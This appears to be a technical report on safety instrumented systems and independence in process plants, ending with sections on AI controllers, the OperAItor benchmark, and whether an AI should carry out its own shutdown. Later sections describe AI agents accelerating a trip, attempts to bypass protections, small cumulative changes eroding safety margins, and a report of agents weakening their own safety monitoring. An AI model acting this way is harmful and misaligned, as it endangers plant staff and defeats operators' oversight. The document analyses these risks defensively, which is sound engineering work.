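Structural evidence is hardest to get in a common architecture, where one processor runs both programs. Tests can show that the control program didn't disturb the shutdown program on a particular day. A *formal proof* can show that it never will, within a stated model of the machine. It is a mathematical argument that covers every possible input and state, and a small program checks each step. For a heater controller, the property might be:

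safety memory after a control step = safety memory before it

The proof must show independence for every state the controller can reach and every step the control program can take. The only exception is a small agreed area for messages such as bypass requests.

The best-known precedent is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that the kernel does what its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* explains that the specification and the compiled program also satisfy a security property called integrity. A program needs a token called a *capability* to access anything in memory. *Time Protection* (2018) describes how an initial program could use capabilities to divide the free memory into two pools, start one process in each with no access to the other pool, and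 then delete itself. One process could be the heater's temperature control and the other its trip.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. *HYDRA* (2017), a paper on a security design that uses seL4, lists them. The hardware must work as specified, and the boot code and a small amount of assembly code must be correct. Direct memory access, which lets a device write to memory without going through the processor, must be off or trustworthy. Otherwise, a network card with direct access could overwrite the trip program, and the kernel could not prevent it.

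Isolating memory is not enough, because a control program that occupies the processor for too long can delay a trip without changing any of the shutdown program's data. *It's Time* (2016) treats isolation in time as a separate problem for the kernel, although seL4 also had a worst-case execution time analysis for one family of processors. The timed fault-injection tests are still necessary.

Until recently, few manufacturers could have undertaken such a proof, because verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered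 239 small test programs. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

Memory errors in a control program can damage a shutdown program beside it, so proofs of this kind are directly relevant to shared controllers. But they cover only single programs running alone on a modelled machine. Somebody would still have to prove that two programs taking turns on one processor stay separate, and prove it for the controller's actual firmware. Because proofs now cost less, a buyer can reasonably ask for this one.

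The hardest part is now deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model become the bottleneck. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in this claim, but the heater example supports it. Suppose the tubes need 30 cubic metres of liquid an hour and the SRS sets the trip limit at 20. A proof that the program closes the valves when flow falls below 20 would be valid, but the tubes would still overheat at 25.

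A proof about software also does not cover a plugged flow meter, a jammed fuel valve or a power surge. It assumes that the hardware works, so it does not cover failure of the shared processor either. The plant can remove interference between programs from its estimate of c, but has to keep the processor's own failure rate in it. An owner given such a proof should ask which firmware version it covers, what it assumes, and whether the manufacturer will repeat it after each update, as seL4's maintainers have committed to do for their main kernel.

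### Independent assessment

People checking a system they designed tend to overlook the same things they overlooked while designing it. IEC 61511 therefore requires a *functional safety assessment*, in which a team judges whether the SIS achieves the safety the plant needs. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the team must have technical, application and operating expertise, and include at least one senior member from outside the project design team. The plant must give the team any relevant information it asks for.

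The standard suggests assessments at five stages: after the SRS, after design, before start-up, after some operating experience, and after a modification or before the plant retires the system. The 2003 edition makes only the assessment before start-up compulsory. In it, the team must confirm, among other things, that the installed SIS matches the SRS, that the project has dealt with earlier recommendations, that the validation tests are complete and that staff have been trained. An assessment after design is optional in that edition but is often more useful for independence, because the team can still remove a shared valve by changing a drawing. A guide from The 61508 Association (2019) covers the assessment at each stage.

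One outsider on the team is a weak requirement. The parent standard, IEC 61508, sets the assessor's required independence according to the SIL, and Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* gives the scale, from an independent person through an independent department to an independent organisation. Lynskey (2026), a consultant at the certifier Intertek, suggests that companies ask whether their arrangements would still comply if the target SIL rose. Adding the feed pump to the list of causes raised the heater's low-flow trip from SIL 2 to SIL 3, so an assessor from the next office may no longer be independent enough.

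In integrated and common architectures, the simplest evidence that the engineering and testing were independent is a list of who programmed and tested each system. If the same person programmed both the temperature control and the trip and signed both test reports, the separate logic solvers give less protection than they appear to.

Assessors can find a missing test or an unsupported claim, but they are much less likely to find something the drawings omit unless they inspect the plant themselves. An outside organisation may also depend on the owner for its next contract, and its engineers probably learnt from the same textbooks as the designers.

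### Proof tests and records during operation

All of this evidence starts to go out of date at start-up, as valves corrode, technicians move to other jobs and programmers change the BPCS. The plant uses a periodic *proof test*, which is meant to reveal dangerous equipment failures that the system does not report by itself. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* sets out what the British regulator expects.

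A full test of the heater's fuel valves stops the heater, so plants often combine several partial tests. The options in Operations Engineer include a nearly end-to-end test while the process runs, moving a valve through part of its stroke, a full test during a shutdown, a check that the closed valve doesn't leak, and tests of supporting systems. Moving a valve a tenth of the way shows that it isn't stuck, but it may still leak or jam further along. The procedure in Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* also covers returning the system to service and comparing the result with earlier tests. Given what happened at Buncefield, the record of the return to service is probably the most valuable part of the test form.

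A proof test of a single device reveals little about independence. Comparing proof test results with the BPCS repair records reveals more. For example, if a flow meter in each system plugs in the same month, this suggests that the process connections share a cause of failure. Testing the two systems at different times also prevents poor work on one day from affecting both.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires owners to compare actual failure rates and demand rates with the ones they assumed. The heater's LOPA used assumed rates of 0.1 flow-controller failures and 0.1 pump failures a year, or about one loss of flow every five years. Two losses in five years would be unremarkable, but four or more would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so the plant should then look for a cause and recalculate. The comparison works only if operators record every loss of flow, including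 those they corrected before the trip acted, unlike at Buncefield, where nobody logged the 14 times the gauge stuck.

A bypass log needs the start and end of each bypass, the reason, and the name of the person who approved it. To check independence, the reviewer should also look for overlaps, because a bypassed SIS flow sensor matters much more when the flow controller is in manual or the tube-temperature alarm is out of service. Separate logs won't show these overlaps.

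#### Changes and reassessment

The same text requires a formal procedure for every change to the SIS except like-for-like replacement. That exception is questionable because a new flow meter with the same part number may contain different firmware, and the replacement switch on Tank 912 came with a lever that nobody understood. The configuration records should identify software versions as well as hardware, and the plant must have a way to keep unauthorised items out of service.

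Gandy explains that a competent person should evaluate each proposed change to the SIS and send it back to the appropriate stage of the life cycle, which may be the original hazard analysis. The dependency table makes this quicker. An engineer who replaces a network switch can see that the network row passed on a test with the old switch, and repeats that test for every SIF that uses the network. BPCS changes need a shorter version of the same check. Retuning the temperature control shouldn't affect any row, but a new data link or a shared software update will affect several.

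Periodic reassessment catches changes that the change procedure missed, such as a temporary cable that became permanent. Regulators may see only a small part of this work. HSE's *Discipline guidance*, which covers the safety reports that major hazard sites submit, calls for the proof-test frequency and how the site derived it. It allows a site to demonstrate maintenance with information from one representative function. A good record for one function is weak evidence about the others, so the owner's review has to cover them all.

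#### The layers below SIL 1

The heater's required PFD depends on the operator's alarm as much as on the trip. If the alarm has been out of service for a year, ten times as many events reach the SIF as the analysis assumed. But protection layers like this alarm are outside the SIS, and until recently no consensus standard covered their maintenance.

ISA has published a standard, ANSI/ISA-84.91.03-2025, on *low-integrity protection layers*, which are instrumented functions outside the SIS that reduce risk by a factor of 10 or less. Minimum fire on a heater is a typical example. Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* explains that owners have to identify the functions they rely on, control changes and bypasses, test the functions and keep documents that show the functions will work. Angela Summers, who co-chaired the committee, says it deliberately avoided writing "another 61511" and suggests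 that companies start with an honest inventory.

The standard is voluntary, and regulators seldom audit plants against such documents before an accident. Kevin Klein of Chevron, another co-chair, expects it to matter mostly afterward, when investigators ask what good practice was. An owner can use it before then by adding the alarm and minimum fire to the same dependency table, test schedule and bypass log as the trip they support.

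## What changes when an AI system runs the process

An *AI controller* is a learned or language-model system that sets targets or commands equipment in a running process. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer can read, as in an ordinary BPCS, and nobody can list in advance what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. The heater's trip needs the same separation from an AI controller as from any other control system. But an AI controller can change how often the process needs the trip, and it can connect control and shutdown in ways that an instrument drawing doesn't show.

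### AI in working plants

Some AI systems only advise. In September 2026, the Texas company ControlRooms launched AI agents that learn how thousands of measurements normally vary together. According to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the agents flag departures from that pattern before conventional alarms sound.

Other systems set targets for ordinary control loops or take over more of the operator's work. Honeywell's Experion Cognition makes automated decisions to handle abnormal situations. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Borouge plans further demonstrations before deciding how widely to use the system, so its use there is not yet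 routine.

A few AI controllers move valves directly, and the best-documented one is at ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not managed to do both. ENEOS Materials and the manufacturer Yokogawa used a simulator of the column to train a controller by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves its score through trial and error.

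Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators spent six months reviewing the program's suggestions and typing in the ones they accepted. In early 2022 the program ran both valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Over the next year it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control. ENEOS agreed to adopt it officially in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026 it had run for more than four years, and the company reported no problems related to the model.

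ENEOS put fixed limits on the program and kept the existing alarms and interlocks active. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they weren't worried, partly because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can switch back to ordinary control. They also recall operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways the operators hadn't thought of. After seeing unfamiliar moves turn out to be right, operators may find it hard to recognise a wrong one, which makes the option to switch back a weaker safeguard.

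Larger installations are newer. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several cooperating AI agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* adds that the agents work through the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions, and that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

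Since 19 November 2026, AI functions have also come as standard in the latest version of Yokogawa's main control system, according to the company's Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that the AI function runs in the same controller as the ordinary loops. Buyers should confirm this with Yokogawa, because it would mean the AI shares a processor with the ordinary control it falls back on.

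### The OperAItor benchmark

Working plants provide little evidence about emergencies because owners don't break equipment to test an AI controller. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses a simulated plant instead. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, and purifies about four tonnes of acetone an hour in a distillation column. The chemistry is simplified, so the simulation doesn't represent any real acetone plant. The simulated plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with a spare for each, and 11 safety instrumented functions (SIFs), six of which stop the whole plant.

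When a statistical monitor or an alarm indicates a fault, the software ranks the likely causes and looks up the equipment involved. A language model then proposes up to three commands. The model can change a loop's target within a set range, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, or request an auxiliary action such as emergency cooling. It cannot bypass a SIF or change a trip limit.

The researchers wrote 20 fault scenarios. Ten have a single fault, such as a stopped pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads low, and ten combine two or three faults. With no agent, 18 of the 20 end in a plant stop. The researchers then ran four language models with five ways of checking each proposal:

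- **No check.** The software sends any command that the interface can carry out.
- **Language-model judge.** A second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal.
- **Simulation.** An exact copy of the simulated plant runs 30 minutes ahead with the proposal and without it.
- **Fixed rules.** A program checks that the proposal cites genuine plant data, names the hazard, stays within the agent's authority and follows the written procedure.
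- **Rules and simulation.** The proposal must pass the fixed rules and a 30-minute forecast.

GPT-5 nano ran under two arrangements. In one it could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted, and in the other only when a new event called for one. The other models ran only under the event-driven arrangement. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios:

| Model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
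|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the event-driven runs, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral with checks reduced the number of stops from 18 to between five and eight. The checks contributed little to this reduction, since each model had only seven stops without them. Checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly, and the most difference for Llama, the smallest model. Llama had 13 stops without checks, seven with fixed rules and 15 with a judge.

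A judge that is the same model as the agent can repeat the agent's mistake, so in LOPA terms it is not an independent layer and should not be credited as one. The fixed rules may have helped Llama by requiring a structured record that steered it towards a usable answer, rather than by blocking bad commands. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, unchecked Llama issued no command, but with the rules it started the spare within two and a half minutes.

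Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops means little. All four models are small, and stronger ones might do better. But in a few extra trials, the larger GPT-5 mini made one of the same mistakes as GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 mini proposed sending more liquid back to the column from a drum that was already draining, although it had the relevant readings.

The researchers also report that the three more capable models, with checks, saved $209,000 to $265,000 compared with having no agent. Without an agent, the 20 scenarios cost $399,000 more than fault-free operation. The researchers treat this gap as a reference level, not as a ceiling on savings. An assumed charge of $20,000 per stop makes up about 90 percent of the gap, so the savings figures add little information beyond the stop counts.

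A plant stop in this benchmark means lost production, not an accident. In four scenarios the condenser loses its cooling, and an offline analysis found no single permitted command that would have kept the plant within its limits, so a controlled shutdown is the right outcome. The stop count understates the number of demands on the safety system because it omits activations of the five safety instrumented functions (SIFs) that act without stopping the plant.

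#### Perfect sensors and a frozen clock

The benchmark assumes that the SIS is independent and does not test that assumption. Its SIFs read the true state of the simulated plant, even when the pressure sensor used for control reads 1.2 bar low. No SIS sensor can drift, plug or share a cable. The valves are more realistic, since one hydrogen vent valve serves both the pressure controller and two of the SIFs, and a fault can keep it from opening. But the results do not show whether an AI controller makes control and shutdown more likely to fail together.

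The plant simulation was also paused while the language model and the checks ran. In the fastest scenario, the plant trips 6.9 minutes after a pump stops. Mistral with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds, or almost 6.8 minutes, per decision. In a real plant, its command would probably have arrived too late. GPT-5 nano without a check took about eight seconds, so the delay depends heavily on the model, the hardware and the kind of check.

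### New connections between control and shutdown

An AI controller can weaken the heater's protection in at least five ways. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Route | What people have observed | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor data | One bad sensor misleading an ordinary controller and its trip | The same fault spreading through an AI model's inputs |
| Write access | A language model changing values on a coating machine with no safety check in between | An AI system bypassing a trip or changing its limit |
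| One tool for both programs | An agent writing and installing control code on a test bench | One mistake appearing in both control and shutdown code |
| Advice about alarms | Products that interpret abnormal conditions for operators | Wrong advice delaying the response to an alarm |
| Operation close to trip limits | Simulated agents bringing a trip forward | More demands on the trips of a real plant |

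#### Shared sensor data

An ordinary flow controller reads one or two instruments, which anyone can find on the drawing. A learned model may read dozens, and the monitor in OperAItor takes 42 inputs. If some of the heater model's inputs are copies of SIS readings, the shared-sensor problem returns, with the connection now inside a trained model. A faulty SIS flow sensor could then lead the AI controller to cut the feed while the same false reading keeps the trip from acting.

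To check whether an AI model depends on sensors in the safety instrumented system (SIS), engineers can trace every input back to its instrument. For each input that comes from the SIS, they can feed the model a frozen or false value on a simulator and see whether the model moves the process towards the limit that sensor guards. If it does, the sensor is a shared device and needs the analysis in clause 11.2.10 of IEC 61511. Removing the input and retraining the model may be easier.

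#### Write access to bypasses and trip limits

Language models already write values to industrial machines. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites a spray-coating machine on which a language model changes values with no safety check between the model and the controller. A heater controlled this way would be at risk if the model's account also had access to the shutdown system's bypasses, resets or trip limits.

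Taukoor and colleagues tested whether language models can judge which commands are safe. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when a protective light beam is clear and unsafe when something blocks it. They took 15 such commands, paired each with a safe and an unsafe machine state, and counted a pair only if the model answered both cases correctly. A model that sees only the command receives identical text in both cases, so any fixed answer must be wrong in one. One of the four models always allowed the command and another always refused. The model that always refused was right 66 percent of the time only because two-thirds of the test cases were unsafe.

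When the models also received the rules and the machine's current state, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, though the same rules defined the right answers. The test was small and used no real equipment, but it supports leaving such decisions to a fixed program that has current readings.

On the heater, bypassing one flow sensor may be acceptable while the other works but dangerous if the other is already bypassed. The SIS should check bypass requests because it tracks which bypasses are active. A filter on the AI side is a poor substitute. In a separate test, the fixed rules in OperAItor blocked only 12 of 20 deliberately improper proposals, although the 12 included four attempts to bypass a protection.

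The plant should test this by having an engineer use the AI controller's own login to attempt every bypass, reset, trip-limit change and program download. The SIS should reject them all. Resets are easy to overlook. OperAItor lets its agents request a reset for a SIF that has acted without stopping the plant, once the reading is back to normal. On a heater, an automatic request like this would leave out the person who is supposed to look at the equipment before it restarts.

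#### One AI tool for both programs

*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI agent most of the engineering work. The agent reads a description of the task, writes the control program, installs it and rewrites it when the requirements change. In the demonstration, three coloured lights represented a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. The agent completed two versions of a sorting task without help after the initial instructions.

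Having an AI agent write a control program has a safety advantage over letting it command equipment in real time, because the finished program is fixed and engineers can verify it. But if one agent writes both a heater's temperature control and the trip that shuts the heater down, a single misreading of the safety requirements specification can put the same wrong flow limit into both. Tests that the agent writes from the same misreading will still pass.

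A different team should therefore write the trip program with a different tool, and people who have not seen either program should write its tests. Planting, say, 20 known mistakes in a copy of the trip program and counting how many the tests catch shows how good the tests are. The agent should also be kept off the safety instrumented system (SIS) workstation, because a tool that installs its own programs there has all the access of an engineer. Frequent rewriting of the control program is also a problem, because each new version can affect the evidence that the trip is independent.

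#### Advice about alarms

An AI that only advises operators can still affect protection. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that AI advice can change how operators interpret alarms and understand the state of the plant. The article is the opinion of a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, not official guidance.

If the heater's flow sensor reads falsely high and the tube-temperature alarm sounds, an AI assistant that relies on the flow reading may suggest that the temperature sensor is faulty, and the operator may spend ten minutes checking it. The alarm has its own sensor, but the operator's response now depends on the failed flow sensor. At Texas City, where no AI was involved, a silent alarm misled an operator in much the same way. The risk may grow if plants use AI to cover for inexperience. The benefits of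 Honeywell's system listed in Hydrocarbon Processing include allowing less experienced operators to run plants and allowing each operator to take on more. Such operators may be less able to reject bad advice.

Simulator drills can test this. The instructor pairs a real alarm with plausible but wrong advice and records whether the operator responds correctly in time. The LOPA assumes that operators miss no more than one alarm in ten. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 29 drills without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The drills should cover several operators and different kinds of wrong advice. If operators fail too often, the assistant can be set to give no advice about any alarm that counts as a protection layer.

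#### Operation close to trip limits

Vyas and Mercangöz describe an agent that made a plant trip sooner. A drum began to leak ten minutes into the run. Without an agent, the plant would have tripped at about 46 minutes. An unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant tripped at about 23 minutes. In another scenario, repeated cuts to the feed rate and changes to the pressure target led to a trip after the original fault had cleared.

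A slower loss of margin may be harder to notice. Koelemij warns that a manipulated AI system could make small changes that each look reasonable but together bring the process closer to danger. An AI controller that earns its score by saving energy might do the same with no attacker involved. OperAItor has a useful way of measuring the remaining distance to a low limit:

margin = (reading − trip limit) / (normal reading − trip limit)

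If the heater's flow is normally 50 cubic metres an hour and the trip limit is 30, a flow of 42 has a margin of 0.6. The combined rules and simulation check rejects a command that would lower the smallest margin over the next half hour by more than 0.2, compared with doing nothing. But five commands that each lower it by 0.15 would all pass, and together they would take the flow from 50 to 35, leaving a margin of 0.25.

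A plant therefore needs both a minimum margin and a limit on each step, and the AI controller must not be able to change either. Engineers should also record each day's lowest margin and compare it with those from the months before the AI controller took over.

### What more demands do to the trip

AI control could increase or reduce how often the shutdown system has to act. OperAItor's agents prevented many plant stops by dealing with faults early. Staff at Yokkaichi want to narrow the variation in liquid level from about 5 percent to about 2 percent either side of the target. Steadier control makes trips less likely if the target stays the same. But operators may be tempted to move the target closer to the limit, where the plant may save energy or make more product.

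If a reading varies around its target in a bell curve, moving the target from five standard deviations away from the trip limit to four makes random crossings of the limit about 90 times as frequent. Demands on the shutdown system caused by broken pumps or valves would not increase in the same way, so total demands would rise by less.

Suppose demands on a trip with a PFD of 0.01 rise from 0.1 to 2 a year. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives a simple estimate of dangerous events, which rises from 0.001 a year (one in 1,000 years) to 0.02 a year (one in 50 years). At two demands a year, the function is also outside *low-demand mode*, the range for which PFD is a suitable measure.

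The simple product then overstates the risk, as Bridges and Dowell's example showed. With a yearly test, this trip has only about 0.02 hidden failures a year, and a failure causes no accident if a test comes before the next demand. With D demands a year, T years between tests and λ hidden failures a year:

accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / DT]

| Demands per year | Simple product | With at most one accident per failure |
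|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The better estimate for two demands a year is one accident in about 88 years, still almost 12 times the original rate, although the trip itself has not changed. Extra testing also helps less. Testing twice as often halves the accident rate at 0.1 demands a year, but cuts it by only about a third at two demands a year, because a demand often arrives before the next test.

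When demands are frequent, the standards measure dangerous failures per hour. The example trip's 0.02 dangerous failures a year come to about 0.0000023 an hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. A plant that introduces an AI controller should therefore decide beforehand how many trips and near-trips it will accept in the first year, and recalculate the required SIL if there are more.

### Does the usual failure rate apply to a learned controller?

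Analysts using LOPA usually assume that a control loop has 0.1 dangerous failures a year, which is close to the lowest rate they can claim under IEC 61511. A particular controller may fail more often, and a plant still has to justify the rate it uses.

Decades of service support that figure for ordinary loops. The ENEOS controller has run for about four years. If it had no dangerous failures in that time, the plant could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 0.75 a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 would take 30 years without a dangerous failure. Some of those four years are also weaker evidence than others, because a new version of the model began operation in April 2022 and the staff have been working on another.

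The target looks more demanding when expressed per decision. Operators at Yokkaichi adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year. An AI controller that acted only that often would have to make fewer than one dangerous decision in 350,000 to stay below 0.1 a year. Pooling records from many plants would help only partly, because each plant trains its model on its own process. Unlike a worn valve, a learned controller may work well for years and then fail every time a particular unfamiliar condition occurs, and one bad decision can move several valves at once.

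A fair comparison has to include what the AI controller replaced, which at Yokkaichi was manual adjustment. The Kenexis training slides assume one human error a year in a task done daily. Until there is better evidence, it is more defensible to assume that a learned controller will have one dangerous failure a year than 0.1 a year.

The heater example shows the effect of that assumption. With one AI failure a year and an operator who misses one alarm in ten, 0.1 events a year reach the SIF. To meet the target of 0.00001 accidents a year, the SIF would need a PFD of 0.0001, which is ten times stricter than before and at the strictest limit of SIL 3.

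A cheaper solution is a fixed limit that stops the AI controller from setting the flow too low. The limit would sit in a part of the BPCS that the AI cannot change. With a PFD of 0.1, it would cut the rate of dangerous low flow back to 0.1 a year. But the AI controller acts through the BPCS, so if the tube-temperature alarm also runs there, the plant can count either the alarm or the limit, not both. Moving the alarm to separate equipment would let the plant count both and bring the required PFD of the trip back to 0.001.

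## Whether an AI controller should carry out its own shutdown

An AI controller that sets a heater's fuel can also turn the fuel off. A plant could use that ability in three quite different ways:

1. *Uncredited shutdown.* The AI controller may start an orderly shutdown through the BPCS. The layer-of-protection analysis ignores this, and engineers design the SIS as if the AI could not stop anything.
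2. *Credited shutdown.* The analysis counts the AI's shutdown as one protection layer, so the plant can buy a less reliable trip.
3. *Replacement.* The AI takes over the work of the SIS, and the heater has no separate trip.

Most of the arguments for self-shutdown support only the uncredited kind.

### Four faults on the heater

Suppose the AI controller moves the feed valve and the fuel control valve through the BPCS. The flow is normally 50 cubic metres an hour, and the SIS trips at 30.

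| Fault | Uncredited shutdown | Credited shutdown | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pump stops | The AI may stop the heater early, with the SIS behind it | The credit can be valid | The AI has to stop the heater every time |
| AI overestimates the flow | The SIS trips on its own sensor | The SIS faces more events than the analysis assumed | Only the operator's alarm is left |
| AI software freezes | The SIS trips if the flow drops | The SIS faces more events than the analysis assumed | Only the alarm is left, unless a separate timer cuts the fuel |
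| Fuel control valve sticks open | The SIS closes its own shut-off valves | The credit is invalid, because the AI acts through the stuck valve | The AI needs shut-off valves of its own |

The overestimate is the most revealing of these faults. Suppose the AI controller estimates the flow from a dozen measurements, and one of them drifts upwards. The controller closes the feed valve a little to bring its estimate back to 50. As the drift continues, the true flow falls to 40, then 30, while the estimate stays near 50. Nothing in the controller's data indicates that a shutdown is needed. If the controller's shutdown is uncredited, the fault does no harm, because the SIS has its own flow sensor and closes the fuel valves.

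Crediting the AI controller's own shutdown leads the analyst to underestimate the accident rate. Assume, as before, that the AI controller fails dangerously once a year and that the operator misses one alarm in ten. If the analyst also gives the AI's shutdown a PFD of 0.1, the calculated rate of events reaching the SIF is 0.01 a year, and a PFD of 0.001 for the SIF appears sufficient. But if the AI's failures always suppress its shutdown, 0.1 events a year reach the SIF, and accidents are ten times as frequent as the target allows.

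Some AI failures may leave the shutdown working. If a fraction c of AI failures disables the shutdown, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is otherwise 0.1, its effective PFD is (1 − c) × 0.1 + c. With c at 0.5, the effective PFD is 0.55, so the shutdown reduces risk by a factor of only about 1.8.

Crediting the AI's shutdown is easier to defend when the feed pump fails for reasons outside the BPCS, as long as the cap on BPCS layers is met. But the credit barely changes the PFD the SIF needs, because the same SIF also has to handle the AI's failures. With only the alarm credited, the AI causes 0.1 events a year and the pump 0.01, so the SIF needs a PFD of 0.000091. Also crediting the AI's shutdown against pump failures cuts the pump's share to 0.001 events a year and relaxes the required PFD to 0.000099.

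Replacing the independent shutdown system with the AI falls far short of the target of one accident in 100,000 years. If half of the AI's dangerous failures also suppress its shutdown, and the operator's alarm is the only other protection, accidents happen about once in 20 years. If only one failure in 100 does so, and the AI responds perfectly to all the others, accidents still happen once in 1,000 years because of the 1/c ceiling. To meet the target, no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 could suppress the shutdown.

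### What an AI shutdown could do better

A low-flow trip responds only to the flow rate. An AI controller could detect a failing pump before the flow gets near the limit, because the pump's discharge pressure falls while its motor draws more current. If the flow starts at 50 cubic metres an hour and drops by one each minute, it reaches a trip limit of 30 after 20 minutes. A controller that identifies the cause when the flow is at 45 has 15 minutes to act before the trip does.

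An AI controller can also stop the heater more gently than an emergency trip. It could lower the fuel in steps while the feed still cools the tubes, give the next unit time to adjust, and close the valves last. If the diagnosis is wrong, operators can reverse a half-finished shutdown while the burners are still lit, whereas after a trip they have to purge the casing and start again.

These advantages matter more where a sudden stop is dangerous. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Cutting the power makes an ordinary industrial robot harmless but makes a walking robot fall over. The walking robot's safe state is a balanced standstill, which it can reach only if its control program keeps working. The researchers, who work for Siemens, could use established methods to assess the light curtain, emergency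 stop and safety controller around the robot, but not the robot's response to the stop command.

Such a robot must therefore carry out some of its own shutdown, although nobody can yet certify that function. This argument does not apply to a heater, which becomes safe when its fuel valves lose power. Ding and colleagues also gave the robot a sensor-based stop for obstacles but left it out of their safety argument, so it is in effect an uncredited shutdown.

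An orderly shutdown can also go wrong. If an AI stopped the feed before lowering the fuel, it would create the demand on the emergency shutdown system that it was trying to avoid. The list of contents for a safety requirements specification in Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* includes process states that are safe individually but hazardous in combination. A stopped feed and firing burners are an example. The AI should therefore only be able to start a fixed sequence that engineers have reviewed, not compose its own. This is less flexible, but the plant can test the sequence once and keep it.

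Even if the safety analysis gives the AI's shutdown no credit, it can come to rely on that shutdown indirectly. Suppose the shutdown works well for five years, and the trip faces half as many demands as the analysis assumed. The records would then seem to justify a less reliable trip, but the lower demand rate depends on the AI, and a new version of the model may not achieve it. The plant should record each demand that the AI prevented and include those demands when it recalculates the SIF.

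### Failures that nobody can list in advance

With an AI controller, the heater would need a PFD of 0.0001. To show with 95 percent confidence that an AI replacing the trip could meet it, the owner would have to test the AI on almost 30,000 demands without a miss. A PFD of 0.1 takes 29 such demands, and 0.001 takes 2,995. A simulator could run 30,000, but the results count only if the simulated demands are a fair sample of what will happen to the real heater. Engineers can simulate only the failures they have thought of, such as a drifting sensor. The plant would also have to repeat the tests after retraining the model.

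Conventional trip programs also contain unforeseen faults, and nobody proves their PFDs by running 30,000 demands. But a low-flow trip compares one reading with one limit, so one engineer can read the whole program and another can check it against the specification. A reviewer can check much less of a learned model's behaviour, because it comes largely from training data.

For a small neural network, engineers can sometimes prove a property such as "whenever the flow reading is below 30, the output is a shutdown". That would remove one objection, although the proof would not help if the reading were wrong. However, a single comparison in a conventional logic solver does the same job. AI is more useful where no simple limit describes the danger, for example in recognising an unstable flame on a camera image. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI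 to become part of a safety instrumented function (SIF) only "in rare cases".

An AI might also interfere with its own safeguards. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described AI agents weakening their own safety monitoring. Those were software agents, not plant controllers, and the cases provide no usable failure rate. This evidence is less relevant to a program that can only move two valves, which has no monitoring to switch off, than to a language-model agent with an engineer's login. The report is a good reason to enforce that agent's limits in the SIS rather than through its instructions.

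### A trip the AI can request but not control

A middle course lets the AI ask the SIS for a trip without giving it any other power over the SIS. In the logic solver, the request is one more condition that can close the fuel valves:

trip = low flow OR loss of flame OR AI request

Because the conditions are joined by OR, the AI cannot prevent a trip by withholding its request. The designer has to ensure separately that the AI cannot delay or reset a trip. Some heater trips wait for a set time while the BPCS tries minimum fire, and the AI must not be able to restart or lengthen that timer. Once the AI has requested a trip, the SIS must hold the valves closed even if the AI withdraws the request. A person then resets the SIS, as after any other trip.

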